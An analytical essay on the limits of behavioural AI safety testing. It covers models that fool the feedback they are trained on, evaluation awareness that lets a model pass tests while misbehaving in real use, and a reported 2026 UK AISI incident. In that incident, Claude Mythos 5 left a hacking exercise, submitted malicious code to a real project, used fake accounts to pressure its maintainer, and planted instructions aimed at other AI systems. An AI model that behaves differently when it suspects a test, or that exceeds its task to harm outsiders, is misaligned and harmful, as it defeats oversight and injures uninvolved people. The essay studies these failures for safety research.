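A system can have an incentive in this sense without wanting anything. When a helper supplies the training signal, fooling the helper is one way to do what training rewards. FAR.AI notes that the adversary may in practice be a "relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent. Pope's argument is therefore only partly reassuring, because training can exploit a flawed helper even if there is no intelligent adversary. Human feedback can correct the helper along the way, but FAR.AI worries that the main system may find new errors faster than people can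 correct them, or learn to fool the people as well.

Imitation is safer because the system only has to match its examples. The closest equivalent to fooling the helper is memorising the examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. But imitation alone reaches only roughly human performance. In amplified imitation, a model answers hard questions by asking copies of itself smaller ones. It has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. It also has unusually good information about their weaknesses, and one bad answer could affect everything built on it.

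Certification by testing belongs in the last row. A test used only for checking gives the system no training signal, but FAR.AI points out that it still puts some pressure on the system if developers use the result to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. Suppose a test misses one misaligned model in ten, and a developer's method always produces misaligned models. If the developer keeps adjusting and retraining, and the test's misses are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the first ten models will pass. A certificate should therefore come with a record of the failed attempts.

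FAR.AI thinks a system that understood its situation and had long-term aims might also try to pass a single final check by deception. FAR.AI considers this difficult, since the system would know only part of the test's design and couldn't practise on it. It favours developing alignment methods that still work when a helper is faulty, though it says this idea needs much more work.

### Systems that can recognise a test

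An image classifier cannot distinguish a picture in a test set from the same picture taken by a camera in use, so it gives the same answer to both. A language model may be able to detect that someone is testing it from the wording of a task or the details of its surroundings. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and the model may or may not act on what it detects.

A model's ability to recognise tests undermines a clean test record in a way that ordinary adversarial examples don't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 tests in 100 and treats all real use as real, testers will see about one failure in 10,000 tests. After 3,000 tests, they have a 74 percent chance of having seen none. If they have seen none, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1 percent, a tenth of the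 true rate in real use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether data can distinguish one explanation from another. Let θ be a hypothesis about how a system behaves in every situation. It determines the probability of each action a:

π_θ(a | h, z)

Here h is the history of the interaction and z is any other information available to the system. The system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on information that is statistically related to the evaluation. Tests can't distinguish hypothesis θ from hypothesis θ′ if

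P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

for every set of results D that the evaluation could produce. A system that always behaves well and one that behaves well only during evaluations can satisfy this equation. Good results then show that the system belongs to a group of possibilities that includes both.

Unlike Arvan's delayed liar, a system that recognises tests could misbehave in much of its ordinary use and still pass them all. But the result assumes that systems can behave flexibly enough to use the signal and that testers see only behaviour. For the two systems to produce identical test results, real use must also contain some signal that never appears in the tests. If the signals are less reliable, the system will sometimes misbehave during tests, as in the numerical example, and enough testing could reveal this. Santos-Grueiro says behavioural tests can still find failures and set limits on behaviour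 within the conditions they cover.

To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. The model complied perfectly when the context explicitly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the context did so only implicitly. The training deliberately made the model's behaviour depend on the signal, so the demonstration shows that standard training methods can produce this behaviour even in a small model, but not how often it develops unintentionally.

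Better tests may also be harder for models to recognise as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish the UK AI Security Institute's realistic coding tests from deployment data. This is encouraging, but a later model may notice differences that these models missed.

### The Mythos 5 incident

The institute (UK AISI) found a serious failure of its own in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. Agents had to complete tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure their full abilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

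In ten of the runs, agents went outside the exercise and took what AISI counted as 19 actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these in a single run, and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer caught and rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

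No hostile user had led the model there. According to AISI, the agent was trying to solve the exercise and kept looking for a way to do it. In some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within the rules, but the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Unlike an image classifier, an agent can try one approach after another and so reach situations its testers never imagined, even when nobody is steering it towards a failure.

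Another contributing factor was that AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people outside the exercise, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed telling. The agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them, so a deployed system may face hostile inputs from other AI systems as well as from people.

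The incident makes premise 4 more plausible for capable agents, but it happened in a test with important safeguards missing, so it doesn't show how often the same model would do this in a released product. Anthropic has reported four other incidents, in which it told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. When Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, it found these four again and no others as serious. Four in 9.2 million isn't a useful failure rate, because all four incidents occurred in evaluations that the same partner built.

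### What happened when AISI replayed the incident

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, reported trying to find out why the model had submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, an agent periodically receives a summary of its earlier work. They took the summary from just before the submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued from that point, with a simulator that had no internet access standing in for the outside world.

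With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but its behaviour hardly changed. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models the researchers compared, six frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people, although the size of the gap between their answers and their behaviour depended on how the question was worded. Mythos 5 could easily have passed a safety test made up of such questions.

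Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs. Later Claude models did so much less often, with Opus 5 at 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 at 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 at zero. But the rate rose in OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so newer models were not safer in general.

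The later Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs, and identified the purpose correctly 45 percent of the time when asked afterwards. Its successors might behave better because Anthropic trained them better, or because they more often recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two explanations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. Anthropic's assessment of the four separate incidents found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 but still at concerning rates, which doesn't show why they behaved better.

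Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the simulator had fabricated its results, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. But models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, though many human programmers use such files. OpenAI has reported that models say they are in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation could therefore still do real damage. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour in tests seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation.

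The incident supports both sides of the dispute about testing. AISI found the failure during an evaluation, which shows that Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved while being watched, and its replays reproduced the failure reliably enough to study. But a low attack rate in a later model is weaker evidence of safety if that model is also better at recognising tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats containment as essential because test environments have to prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

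Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs. By the rule of three, its attack rate in such scenarios would be below about 1 percent if the runs were independent and the model behaved the same when it didn't suspect a test. The runs were only partly independent, because they covered 100 scenarios three times each. AISI could improve on that by writing more scenarios, but more runs that the model recognises as tests would not show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.
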